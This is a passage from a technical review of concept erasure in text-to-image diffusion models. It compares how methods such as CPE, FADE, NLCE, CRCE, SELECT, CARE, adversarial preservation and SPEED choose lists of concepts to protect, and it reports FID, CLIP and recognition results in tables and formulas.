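| Snoopy | 103.50 | 50.33 |
| SpongeBob | 120.97 | 57.35 |
| Pikachu | 98.70 | 42.69 |
| Dog | 37.80 | 16.52 |
| Legislator | 60.61 | 27.29 |

The scores fell by 51 to 57 per cent for both cartoon characters and unrelated concepts. The characters still had the most damage because they had started with the most. Some of the improvement may come from weaker erasure. Mickey's CLIP score was 71.94 in the original model, 45.68 after erasure without the sampling, and 53.67 after erasure with it.

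The full version of SPM also has a gate that weakens the adapter when a prompt has little to do with the target. Li and colleagues tested SPM without this gate, which shows the effect of the sampling more clearly. When SPM and UCE, the closed-form method, had erased Snoopy about equally well, SPM changed pictures from COCO captions less, with an FID of 20.86 against UCE's 22.18. But it changed Mickey far more, with an FID of 43.03 against 24.87, and also did worse on SpongeBob, Pikachu and Hello Kitty. The methods differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern from sampling that favours distant concepts.

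Many random embeddings may also not correspond to anything. Li and colleagues argue that adding random noise to an embedding can produce one that yields only a meaningless image, and that protecting it uses up capacity the edit needs. They restrict the noise to directions that barely change the edited matrix's output, so the result stays close in meaning to the original concept. Unrestricted noise can still help, at least when it is added to concepts that are already relevant. In the Van Gogh test, adding random variations of the most affected artists lowered the average FID for the four other artists from 38.02 to 32.62, and restricted noise lowered it to 29.35.

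### Good COCO scores, damaged Picassos

Testing on COCO captions can make a generic list look better than it is. Li and colleagues compared five methods after erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Concept Ablation comes from Kumari's team, and RECE is another closed-form method. Both FID columns compare pictures generated before and after the erasure.

| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO | FID, Picasso |
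|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.75 | 26.53 | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 28.16 | 26.46 | 18.36 | 77.01 |
| MACE | 26.66 | 26.50 | 23.15 | 69.92 |
| RECE | 26.39 | 26.52 | 23.54 | 60.57 |
| UCE | 28.10 | 26.54 | 19.63 | 43.02 |
| SPEED | 26.29 | 26.55 | 20.36 | 35.86 |

The CLIP scores on COCO are nearly identical across methods. Concept Ablation has the best FID on COCO captions, but it changed Picasso more than any other method, and more than twice as much as SPEED did. It also changed Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio the most. More thorough erasure can't explain these changes, because Concept Ablation lowered the Van Gogh score the least.

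The two FID columns use different numbers of pictures, which affects the scale, so they are best used to compare methods within a column. FID also measures change rather than loss, so a high score for Picasso could mean that the model draws different pictures that are still recognisably in his style. SPEED's retain list came from 1,734 artistic styles, which gave it an advantage on other artists that a list of everyday captions would not provide.

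The Mickey experiment shows even more clearly that random captions can miss damage to specific concepts. With no protection, the FID on COCO captions rose only from 13.24 to 13.66, while Snoopy's reached 103.50. These scores aren't directly comparable because the COCO score uses real photographs as its reference. But anyone who looked only at the COCO result would have concluded that the erasure needed no retain list.

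The problem is worse when a method protects COCO captions and researchers then test it on COCO captions. A good score then mostly shows that the model still works on the kind of prompt the method protected.

COCO scores can also miss the loss of concepts that often appear alongside the target. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that after AdvUnlearn and two other methods erased "nudity", the models often failed to draw anyone when asked for "a person". Existing methods also tended to lose stars when erasing Van Gogh, and fresh water when erasing the tench, a freshwater fish. Kim and colleagues blame overly generic protected lists, including ImageNet classes and prompts written by language models.

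They propose a more direct test: prompt the edited model with the co-occurring concept, such as "person", and use CLIP to check whether that word fits the picture better than 80 unrelated object names. Across targets and methods, the results correlated strongly with human counts of pictures that contained the concept (r = 0.905). Unlike COCO captions, this test requires someone to choose in advance which concept to check.

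### What random captions are good for

Random captions take little effort to use, and an editor doesn't have to guess which concepts are vulnerable. They are most useful when an erasure is strong enough to damage the model broadly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw such damage when they trained ESD to resist prompts designed to bring nudity back. Those prompts succeeded 43 per cent of the time instead of 73, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, and ordinary prompts produced visibly worse pictures. The team added its list of everyday objects to counter this loss.

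Erasing many targets at once can also cause broad damage. When Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with UCE, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.53 to 13.49. With MACE, which protects COCO captions as well as other celebrities, it fell only to 24.80. Protecting the captions probably explains part of the difference, though MACE also trains a separate module for each celebrity. Here the damage did show up in the COCO score, because it extended to everyday prompts.

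Generic prompts can take a lot of compute, however. Selective Amnesia, an earlier method, generates pictures from 5,000 prompts written by a language model and trains on them during erasure. Lyu and colleagues report that generating the pictures alone takes more than 80 GPU-hours. In their tests, erasing Van Gogh with Selective Amnesia still changed Picasso and Rembrandt more than erasing him with ESD, which had no retain list. Unrelated entries may also fail to keep pictures free of flaws, as Amara and colleagues found with "house".

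The editor therefore still has to name any close neighbours that need protecting. MACE allows for this by weighting general captions and chosen concepts separately. When it erases a single celebrity, each term from the captions has a weight of 0.0001 and each term from the list of other celebrities has a weight of 0.8. The captions supply many more terms, so the two groups differ less in total influence than in weight per term, but the weighting lets a short list of relevant names count alongside a very large set of everyday captions.

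## How are lists of similar concepts drawn up, by similarity or by a language model?

To list the similar concepts to protect, some methods rank a fixed set of candidates by similarity to the concept being erased, others ask a language model for suggestions, and several do both.

Listing well-chosen names protects similar concepts better than listing everyday captions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* while erasing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, CPE, trains a small module for each target and attaches it to the cross-attention layers. A retain term pushes the module's output towards zero for every listed entry. The team changed only the list. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the celebrity, in per cent.

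| Retain list | Erased celebrities | Celebrities to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 50 similar celebrities and 100 phrases related to "celebrities" | 0.37 | 88.26 |
| Similar celebrities only | 0.63 | 87.75 |
| Related phrases only | 0.31 | 83.54 |
| COCO captions | 0.26 | 81.56 |
| Original model | 91.35 | 90.86 |

The celebrities to keep lost about 9 percentage points with captions and less than 3 with the combined list. Erasure was almost complete in every case, so differences in its strength explain little of the gap. Most of the benefit came from the names of similar people, and phrases about celebrities in general added little.

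This test isolates the effect of a retain list unusually well, though it covers only one kind of target. CPE also has a gate that limits damage to other concepts, so the choice of list might matter more for a method without a gate.

### Ranking candidates by how they look

FADE, the method in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, starts from a set of named classes, such as the breeds in the Stanford Dogs collection. It builds a list in four steps:

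1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates pictures of the classes.
2. CLIP converts the pictures into vectors.
3. FADE ranks the other classes by the cosine similarity of their pictures to the target's.
4. The five nearest classes become the retain list.

Training then runs for 500 steps on a loss with three terms, one for erasure (default weight 3), one for the five neighbours (1,000) and one for guidance (50). The weights alone don't show which term dominates, because the terms may differ in scale.

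Comparing pictures instead of names can avoid confusion when a name is ambiguous. "Sweet William" could be read as a man's name, but the original model's pictures show a flower, and FADE correctly lists it as a neighbour of the blanket flower.

The supplement to the FADE paper justifies the ranking with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, labelling a picture by its nearest neighbours becomes equivalent to Naive Bayes, a standard statistical classifier, as the numbers of examples and neighbours grow without limit. But FADE uses only five neighbours, and the theorem concerns labelling pictures rather than predicting what an erasure will damage. More practical support comes from ImageNet, where FADE's lists closely matched hand-made groups of similar classes.

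The table shows the percentage of pictures that a classifier assigned to the right breed after FADE and each of five other methods erased "Welsh springer spaniel". The five breeds below the target make up FADE's retain list.

| Breed | Original | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | Concept Ablation | SPM | Receler | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh springer spaniel (target) | 99 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
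| Brittany spaniel | 95 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 55 | 0 | 82 |
| English springer | 90 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 24 | 0 | 90 |
| English setter | 94 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 74 | 0 | 93 |
| Cocker spaniel | 99 | 40 | 0 | 82 | 84 | 0 | 99 |
| Sussex spaniel | 100 | 61 | 0 | 85 | 89 | 12 | 100 |

FADE removed the target and left four of its five neighbours almost untouched. The fifth, the Brittany spaniel, lost 14 points despite being on the list. When FADE erased "blanket flower", recognition of osteospermum, also a listed concept, fell from 99.5 to 83.2 per cent. Listing a concept therefore reduces the damage to it but doesn't always prevent it.

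The supplement reports no test in which the other methods are given the same five names, or in which FADE is given five different ones. The table is good evidence for FADE as a whole, but it can't show how much of the result comes from choosing neighbours by appearance.

The classifier found almost no trace of FADE's targets, but human judges scored it at only 52 per cent for erasing the targets they saw and 70 per cent for keeping the neighbours. ESD scored 73 and 37, and SPM 41 and 62, so FADE still had the best balance. People may have given FADE a lower erasure score than the classifier did because many of them can't tell one spaniel from another, and so still see the target when the model draws a close relative.

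FADE needs a ready-made set of classes. NLCE, the method in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026), searches a much larger pool, such as the titles of Wikipedia articles. It first finds the titles whose text embeddings are closest to the target's. It then drops abstract titles, using a model that scores how concrete a term is, and obscure ones, using Wikipedia page views. Finally, it uses CLIP to rank the rest by visual similarity to the target.

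The concreteness filter should remove entries such as "divorce", which appeared among the nearest words to "garbage truck" in the embedding list from Bui's team. The popularity filter is riskier. It saves effort on things the model probably can't draw, but it may discard rare concepts that the model draws weakly and that an erasure could easily damage.

NLCE uses its neighbours without any training. It multiplies $W_k$ and $W_v$ in each cross-attention layer by the matrix

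$$P=I-\beta P_F+\gamma P_N P_F.$$

$P_F$ extracts the part of a vector that lies along the target's main directions, and $P_N$ does the same for the neighbours' directions. The first two terms remove a share $\beta$ of the target's part. The last term adds back a share $\gamma$ of whatever in that part also lies along the neighbours' directions. If the target is a breed of dog, this should remove its distinctive markings and restore much of the general shape of a dog. Two later stages find the regions of the picture where the target still has influence and suppress it there.

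When Shi and colleagues erased the bluetick, a breed of hound, NLCE and the closed-form method RECE both removed it completely. Other breeds stayed recognisable in 76 per cent of pictures with NLCE and 73 per cent with RECE. The gap was much wider when the researchers erased ten breeds at once. With NLCE, the remaining breeds were recognisable in 92 per cent of pictures and the erased breeds in 27 per cent. Among the other methods that cut recognition of the erased breeds to below half, the best kept the remaining breeds recognisable in 60 per cent of pictures.

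The main ablation experiment removes NLCE's later stages to see what they contribute, but it never replaces the neighbour list. It therefore can't show whether searching Wikipedia finds better names than a simpler search would.

### Asking a language model

A language model can suggest similar concepts when a target, such as a cartoon character, has no ready-made set of classes. CPE uses a language model to build a large pool of names for a whole domain, such as celebrities, then selects the entries most similar to each target for protection.

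*CRCE* leaves more of the decision to the language model because distances between CLIP embeddings can be misleading. It reports these distances from "dog":

| Term | Distance from "dog" |
|---|---|
| cat | 0.419 |
| pig | 0.466 |
| service dog | 0.533 |
| guide dog | 0.539 |

No single distance cut-off can separate the concepts to erase from those to keep, because any cut-off wide enough to erase guide dogs would also erase cats and pigs.

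CRCE therefore asks a language model for two lists: synonyms and other expressions to erase along with the target, and distinct but similar concepts to keep. For "dog", the first list includes "puppy" and "Chihuahua", and the second includes "cat" and "coyote". The language model also rates how certain it is about each entry, from "very low" to "very high", and CRCE converts the ratings into weights from 0.2 to 1. It adds both lists to the ESD loss:

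$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}w_s\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(s)-\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}(c)\big\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}w_r\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(r)-\epsilon_\theta(r)\big\|^2$$

Here $s$ is an expression to erase, $r$ is a concept to keep, and $w_s$ and $w_r$ are their weights. ESD trains the model to match $\epsilon_{\text{ESD}}(c)$, a prediction steered away from the target $c$. Each training step draws five expressions to erase and three concepts to keep.

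A weakness of the weights is that they reflect how confident the language model is that a concept belongs on its list, which needn't match how badly the erasure would damage that concept. A doubtful entry may be damaged more than an obvious one.

CRCE left some entries from both lists out of training and used them for testing. The table gives the percentage of pictures that were still recognisable, averaged over 20 objects.

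| Prompts | Original model | ESD | CRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 83 | 3 | 1 |
| Synonyms held back from training | 92 | 40 | 26 |
| Concepts to keep, used in training | 81 | 74 | 85 |
| Concepts to keep, held back from training | 81 | 70 | 80 |

CRCE erased more of the synonyms than ESD and did less damage to neighbours, including those it had not trained on. But the training and test entries came from the same language model, so any kind of neighbour that the model never produces will be missing from both.

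In *Beyond Fixed Anchors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for the target's siblings, which are concepts in the same category with different defining features. Cats and dogs, for example, are siblings in the category of pets. Their method, SELECT, then scores the siblings in two ways.

The first score, contextual activation, measures how strongly a sibling suggests things that people associate with the target. It uses BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and templates such as "[concept] often appears with [blank]". If $W(x,w)$ is the probability that BERT fills the blank with the word $w$ when the concept is $x$, the score of a sibling $a$ for the target $c$ is

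$$U(a)=\frac{W(a,w)}{W(c,w)}.$$

Lower scores are better because familiar surroundings are then less likely to make the target reappear. For "car", "train" scored 0.27 and "truck" scored 1.34.

The second score, semantic coherence, measures how natural a prompt sounds after the sibling replaces the target. It compares the prompt's perplexity before and after the replacement. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

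Both scores are used to choose the replacement concept, and the other siblings then go on the retain list. Neither score estimates how much the erasure would damage a sibling. The table shows some of the resulting lists.

| Target | Replacement | Retain list |
|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | raccoon, lion, tiger, bear, wolf |
| corgi | dachshund | poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua, pug |
| garbage truck | excavator | front loader, grader, ambulance, taxi, fire truck |
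| Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man, Superman, Wonder Woman, The Flash, Aquaman |

These lists are sensible, but the instructions to the language model rule out broader terms, so "truck" can't appear on the list for "garbage truck", or "dog" on the list for "corgi", although both should survive. The lists also omit the replacement, whereas Kumari's team listed theirs, "cat", when erasing "Grumpy Cat".

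Using a close neighbour as the replacement can also make the model somewhat worse at drawing neighbouring concepts. The FADE supplement reports a test in which Concept Ablation erased "Welsh springer spaniel". With "dog" as the replacement, the classifier recognised the five neighbouring breeds in 67 per cent of pictures on average. With "English springer", it recognised them in 61 per cent, although the target was erased more thoroughly.

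An early version of the SELECT paper reports results for ten targets. After erasure with SELECT, the target was recognisable in 3.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 27 per cent for a fixed general replacement. Neighbours were recognisable in 95.5 per cent of pictures with SELECT and 88.4 per cent with the fixed replacement. For "bird", however, SELECT kept neighbours recognisable in only 83 per cent of pictures, compared with 96 per cent for the fixed replacement.

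It is hard to tell how much the sibling lists contributed to results like these, because the replacement and the list change together. In the current version's tests on objects, the fixed replacements come with random retain lists. The list for "cat", for example, contains "piano", "keyboard", "toaster", "microphone" and "projector". Zhang and colleagues do compare pictures made with and without the sibling list after erasing "banana". Apples, coconuts, mangoes and pineapples look worse without it, but they give no numbers for that comparison.

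Sibling lists also cause problems when there are many targets, because one target's siblings may be targets themselves. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities or artistic styles at once, they dropped the sibling lists and gave every method the same 100 concepts to keep.

### Filling the gaps between names

A model can also overfit to a short list, learning to leave those exact entries alone while still damaging the concepts around them. Lee and colleagues try to prevent this by training CPE on blends of listed entries. They take the embeddings $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two entries, add random noise $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, and mix the results:

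$$\tilde{E}=\zeta(E_1+\delta\xi_1)+(1-\zeta)(E_2+\delta\xi_2)$$

The mixing proportion $\zeta$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ sets the amount of noise. A blend of two celebrities only has to cover part of the space where other celebrities lie, so it needn't correspond to a real person.

The table shows the effect on the same 50 erased celebrities and 100 celebrities to keep, again in per cent recognised.

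| Noise $\delta$ | Mixing | Erased celebrities | Celebrities to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.37 | 86.73 |
| 0.001 | no | 0.31 | 87.03 |
| 0.001 | yes | 0.37 | 88.26 |
| 0.01 | yes | 23.56 | 89.53 |
| 0.1 | yes | 50.39 | 90.42 |

Noise and mixing together added 1.5 percentage points at the setting the team chose. Replacing captions with the combined list had added nearly 7, so the choice of entries mattered much more than noise and mixing.

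More noise protected the other celebrities even better, but it also brought the erased ones back, presumably because the noisy entries had spread far enough to cover them too.

### When a list protects the target

A retain list can cause the same problem without any noise if its entries are too close to the target. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduced CARE, which shows this most directly because it uses the list to decide which part of the target to erase.

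CARE builds on AdaVD, a method that leaves the weights alone and edits the values in cross-attention while the model generates a picture. AdaVD records the target's value $t$ and removes the part of other values that lies along it. The trouble is that the value for "Bruce Lee" also contains features common to all faces. CARE records the values of a few kept concepts, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. It then replaces $t$ with

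$$d=\left(\frac{1}{M}B^TB+\gamma I\right)^{-1}t,$$

where $M$ is the number of kept concepts. The inverse shrinks the directions in which the kept concepts have large components, so $d$ retains mostly what is distinctive about the target.

To illustrate the effect in two dimensions, suppose the first coordinate stands for faces in general and the second for what is special about Bruce Lee, with $t=(1,1)$. Suppose also that the kept concepts have an average squared component of 1 along the first coordinate and none along the second. With $\gamma=0.2$, $d$ is about $(0.8,5)$, which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. At full strength, AdaVD would shift an ordinary face at $(1,0)$ by 0.71, while CARE would shift it by 0.16.

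If $\gamma$ is very large, the list has no influence and CARE becomes AdaVD. If $\gamma$ is very small, CARE leaves any combination of the kept concepts' values almost unchanged, but it may no longer erase the target. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score stayed near 30, about where it was before the erasure, when $\gamma$ was 0.05 or 0.1, and fell to 17 when $\gamma$ was 0.2.

AdaVD is CARE without a list, so comparing the two shows what the list adds. When erasing Bruce Lee, CARE lowered his CLIP score to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for AdaVD. CARE also changed pictures of other people less. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD, and for Marilyn Monroe it was 3.29 with CARE and 6.68 with AdaVD.

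The results for cartoon characters are less clear because the FID and CLIP scores conflict. After CARE erased Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob was only 7.42, which suggests that his pictures hardly changed. But his CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, compared with 27.25 after AdaVD erased Snoopy. The paper treats the CLIP scores of kept concepts as secondary. CARE also erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did when both Snoopy and Mickey were targets.

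Upman and colleagues also tested different lists while trying to erase Bruce Lee but keep Tom Cruise. Lower is better in both columns.

| Kept concepts | CLIP score, Bruce Lee | FID, Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| None (AdaVD) | 18.95 | 11.72 |
| Default list, separate from the target | 17.19 | 6.53 |
| Concepts related to the target | 22.88 | 9.98 |

The related list gave the worst erasure of the three and protected Tom Cruise less well than the default list. According to the team, it contained so much of what makes Bruce Lee distinctive that CARE protected him too. That explains the weak erasure, but not the weaker protection of Tom Cruise. The paper doesn't name the concepts on either list, so it gives little guidance on how closely related to the target they can be before erasure suffers. The test also used just one target, one person to keep and one random seed.

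This seems to conflict with CPE, for which similar celebrities made the best entries, but the two methods use their lists differently. CPE trains an erase term alongside the retain term, so the erase term can counteract entries that are too close to the target. In CARE, the list directly determines which features count as shared, and nothing corrects for entries that are too close. An editor should therefore be more cautious about listing close neighbours when using a method like CARE.

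### What each source of names misses

One example is the tench, a freshwater fish in the carp family. The table's entries are inferred from how each source works, not from an experiment.

| Source of names | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes | goldfish, then more distant fish such as eels and sturgeon | carp and bream, which aren't among the classes |
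| Similarity of text embeddings | other fish names, mixed with irrelevant words | neighbours whose names the text encoder places far away |
| Similarity of generated pictures | fish that the model draws like a tench | anything outside the set of candidates |
| A language model asked for similar fish | carp, bream, rudd, roach | damage specific to this image generator |

The roach is a correct suggestion because it is a close relative of the tench, but an image generator may well draw an insect for "roach", in which case the list would protect cockroaches. *CRCE* specifies the meaning of such names, as in "bat (animal)" and "bat (sports equipment)". Generating a few pictures of each suggested name would also catch the mistake and reveal any fish that the generator already can't draw.

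Kim and colleagues found that existing methods tended to lose "fresh water" when they erased the tench, but none of the four sources is likely to list it. FADE ranks other classes, while the prompts for CRCE and SELECT ask for concepts in the same category as the target. A language model could probably suggest "river" or "angler" if asked what else appears in photographs of tench. Such concepts are therefore missing partly because of what is asked for, and not just because of the source.

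Two actual lists for "garbage truck" each missed at least two of the three concepts that Bui's team found damaged, "boat", "car" and "bus". The team's embedding list included only "bus", and SELECT's list of five included none of them, although protecting "taxi" may help "car". The embedding list had ten times as many entries, and SELECT uses a different erasure method, so the comparison doesn't establish which source is better.

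Combining the two sources makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A language model can suggest names that a class collection lacks, and comparing generated pictures can remove suggestions that the image generator renders as something else. CPE and NLCE already pair a broad pool with a similarity ranking, but like the other methods here, they choose entries without measuring which concepts the erasure damages.

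## Can the most vulnerable concepts be found automatically?

An editor can also use the image generator to find out which concepts need protecting. Adversarial preservation, from Bui and colleagues, searches throughout training for the word that the erasure is currently disturbing most. SPEED calculates in advance how far each candidate would move if nothing protected it. ReCARE, from Kim and colleagues, generates pictures of the target and lists the other things that appear in them. The main experiments for all three used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

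### Searching while the model trains

Adversarial preservation grew out of the finding that different targets damage different concepts. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta'}\;\max_{c_a\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2\Big].$$

This is the earlier fine-tuning objective with a neutral prompt $c_n$ as the replacement and a new way of choosing the retained concept $c_a$. The inner maximisation searches a set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$ for the one on which the edited and original models differ most. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to erase the target and reduce that difference. The retained concept changes as the model does, so the editor doesn't use a fixed retain list.

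Checking every candidate at every training step would take far too long. A faster option is to adjust the embedding freely along the gradient, the direction in which the difference between the two models grows fastest. Bui and colleagues tried this for "garbage truck", starting from the target's own embedding. The search quickly collapsed to an embedding that produced only a background in the truck's colours.

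The paper gives no explanation for the collapse, but it may be that the objective rewards any embedding on which the two models disagree, whether or not a written prompt could produce it. An unconstrained search can therefore drift away from the embeddings of real words, and protecting the embedding it finds may do little to protect the things people ask the model to draw.

The team kept the search on real words with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. Each candidate word has an embedding $e_i$ and a weight $\pi_i$, and the weights add up to one. The method adds random noise $g_i$ to the logarithm of each weight and calculates

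$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad c_a=\sum_i y_i\,e_i .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the mixture spreads over the words. Suppose $\log\pi_i+g_i$ is 1 for "truck", 0.5 for "bus" and 0 for "road". With $\tau=1$, the mixture is 51 per cent "truck", 31 per cent "bus" and 19 per cent "road". With $\tau=0.1$, it is over 99 per cent "truck", so $c_a$ is almost exactly the embedding of a real word. The mixture still changes smoothly with the weights, so the search can follow a gradient.

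Training alternates between two procedures:

1. **Find the adversarial concept.** With the model held still, take two gradient steps on the word weights to increase the retain term, then form $c_a$ from the result.
2. **Update the model.** With $c_a$ held still, take one gradient step on the model's weights to reduce the erase and retain terms together.

A full run on a single A100 graphics processor took less than an hour for most targets and less than six hours for "nudity", which requires changes to more of the network.

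### Five classes at once

The main test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes that includes the garbage truck, church, tench and French horn. Bui and colleagues erased five classes at once and checked whether the model could still draw the other five. They did this for four different sets of five and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the right class.

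| Method | Erased classes, top guess | Other classes, top guess | Other classes, top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0 | 78.0 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 4.5 | 41.2 | 56.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.6 | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 23.4 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4 | 55.2 | 79.9 |

Concept Ablation is the fairest comparison because it erased the targets about as well as adversarial preservation did. Adversarial preservation kept the other classes recognisable in a larger share of pictures, by 11 percentage points, but that share was still 23 points lower than with the original model. Most of the remaining classes have little in common with the erased ones, so the test mainly measures the broad damage from erasing several things at once and is weaker evidence of the effect on closely related concepts.

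When "nudity" was erased with adversarial preservation, a detector found exposed body parts in 3.6 per cent of pictures, compared with 5.3 per cent for ESD and 6.9 per cent for UCE. Adversarial preservation also had the best FID on COCO captions of the methods tested, at 15.52 against 15.98 for UCE and 17.14 for ESD. But neither result measures whether "women" and "person" were preserved.

The results for artists were more mixed. The team erased several artists, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and measured changes to the others with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. Adversarial preservation erased the targets most thoroughly by CLIP score, but UCE changed the other artists less, with an LPIPS of 0.40 compared with 0.47 for adversarial preservation.

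### Which words the search can reach

The result for artists may be weaker because the search takes its candidates from the Oxford 3000. This is a list of common English words, so the search can't protect a painter such as Thomas Kinkade by name. The words on the list closest to "Kelly McKernan" include "voice", "between", "emotional" and "blue".

Each step of the search has to process the embeddings of all the candidates, so Bui and colleagues kept only the 100 of the 3,000 words whose embeddings were closest to the target's, or 50 for "nudity". Those 50 don't include "person", "woman" or "man", so the search could never choose them. Yet in the team's comparison of single retained concepts, "person" had protected other concepts much better than a neutral prompt did.

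The shortlist also contains "naked" and "breast", which someone erasing nudity would want to erase too. The objective doesn't stop the search from protecting them, and "naked" is a likely choice because erasing "nudity" damages it heavily. The erasure results were still strong, so if the search did protect such words, it seems to have done little harm.

It makes sense to start with concepts near the target. In a test with ten targets, Zhang and colleagues found that erasure damaged nearby concepts much more than randomly chosen ones. The adversarial preservation method draws up its shortlist using similarity between text embeddings, but the paper's own appendix shows that this similarity doesn't track the damage from erasing "nudity". Apart from "naked", the concept closest to "nudity" was the empty prompt, which was damaged least.

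The choice of vocabulary mattered more than the number of words on the shortlist. In tests on one set of five Imagenette classes, increasing the shortlist from 20 words to 100 made the erasure more complete but raised recognition of the other classes only from 63.3 to 63.8 per cent. Switching from the Oxford words to CLIP's vocabulary, after the team had filtered out its meaningless fragments, raised recognition from 63.8 to 69.2 per cent and weakened erasure by less than one point.

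Increasing each search from two gradient steps to eight lowered recognition of the other classes from 63.8 to 54.1 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why. The retained concept may have moved too far between training steps for the model to converge, but one set of classes is too little evidence to be sure.

The words the search selects can also look strange. As Bui and colleagues erased "garbage truck" and four other classes, the word chosen for "garbage truck" changed from "truck" to "title", then "morning", and finally "great". The pictures generated from these words changed smoothly, which the team counts as an advantage because the search follows visual content rather than particular keywords.

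That interpretation is plausible, since an edited model may no longer draw a word in the usual way. It also means a person can't check the list by reading it. "Truck" is an obvious thing to protect, but someone who saw "great" on the list would have to look at the pictures to know what the method was protecting.

### Calculating the shift in advance

SPEED doesn't need a search during training because its edit has a closed-form solution. Li and colleagues first calculate the edit that would erase the targets if there were no retain list at all:

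$$\Delta_{\text{erase}}=W\big(C_*C_1^T-C_1C_1^T\big)\big(I+C_1C_1^T\big)^{-1}$$

The columns of $C_1$ are the embeddings of the targets, and those of $C_*$ are the embeddings of their replacements. $W$ is the matrix to be edited. SPEED edits only the value matrices in cross-attention, because editing the key matrices as well did more damage to other concepts. The prior shift of a candidate $u$ is $\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}u\|^2$, the squared distance that the unprotected edit would move its value. SPEED keeps the candidates whose shift is above the average for the whole list. It discards the rest because a null-space edit has fewer directions available when the list covers more of them.

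With one target $c$ and one replacement $c^*$, this is the squared length of the movement given earlier for an empty retain list, with $\lambda$ set to 1:

$$\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}u\|^2=\frac{(c\cdot u)^2}{(1+\|c\|^2)^2}\;\|W(c^*-c)\|^2 .$$

To see how the filter works, suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and $W$ leaves them unchanged. Let "Van Gogh" be $(1,0)$ and its replacement, "art", be $(0,1)$. Each candidate's prior shift is then half the square of its first coordinate. The coordinates in this table are invented.

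| Candidate | First coordinate | Prior shift | Above the average of 0.159? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauguin | 0.9 | 0.405 | yes |
| Picasso | 0.6 | 0.180 | yes |
| Caravaggio | 0.3 | 0.045 | no |
| Pixel art | 0.1 | 0.005 | no |

SPEED would protect Gauguin and Picasso. Suppose someone adds "Vincent" to the candidates, with a first coordinate of 1 and so a prior shift of 0.5. The average shift rises to 0.227, and Picasso drops off the list even though the erasure would move the Picasso concept as far as before. The filter would also protect "Vincent", which is another name for the target, so the editor has to remove synonyms of the target from the candidates before the filter runs.

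In the simplified formula, everything except $c\cdot u$ is the same for all candidates when there is only one target, so the model's weights and the replacement affect the size of every shift but not the ranking. The filter therefore ranks candidates by the overlap between their text embeddings and the target's, much as simpler methods do, although Li and colleagues describe the prior shift as consistent with the model because it uses the model's own weights. With several targets, the weights and replacements can change the order.

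The result on text similarity for "nudity" is therefore relevant to SPEED too, though it doesn't apply directly. The nudity test involved fine-tuning layers outside cross-attention, whereas the prior shift is the exact movement that an unprotected closed-form edit would cause. We can't tell from the formula whether a given movement will spoil the picture.

### Adding variations

Filtering leaves a short list, which SPEED then expands with altered copies of the embeddings on it. To find the directions that the matrix $W$ nearly ignores, it uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. If $P_{\min}$ is the projection onto the directions with the smallest factors and $\epsilon$ is random noise, a variation of $c_0$ is

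$$c_0'=c_0+\epsilon P_{\min}.$$

For example, suppose $W$ leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1. Adding 0.5 to an embedding's first coordinate moves the output by 0.5, while adding it to the second moves the output by only 0.05. The second change therefore gives a new embedding for which the edited layer's output is almost the same as for the original. SPEED makes ten variations of each concept and adds those that pass the above-average filter to the list.

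The table gives the full results of the Van Gogh test, including how well each version erased him. Lower is better in every column.

| Version of SPEED | CLIP score, Van Gogh | Average FID, four other artists | FID, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of candidates | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| Empty prompt and start marker also fixed | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| Filtering added | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
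| Filtering and random variations | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| Filtering and directed variations | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

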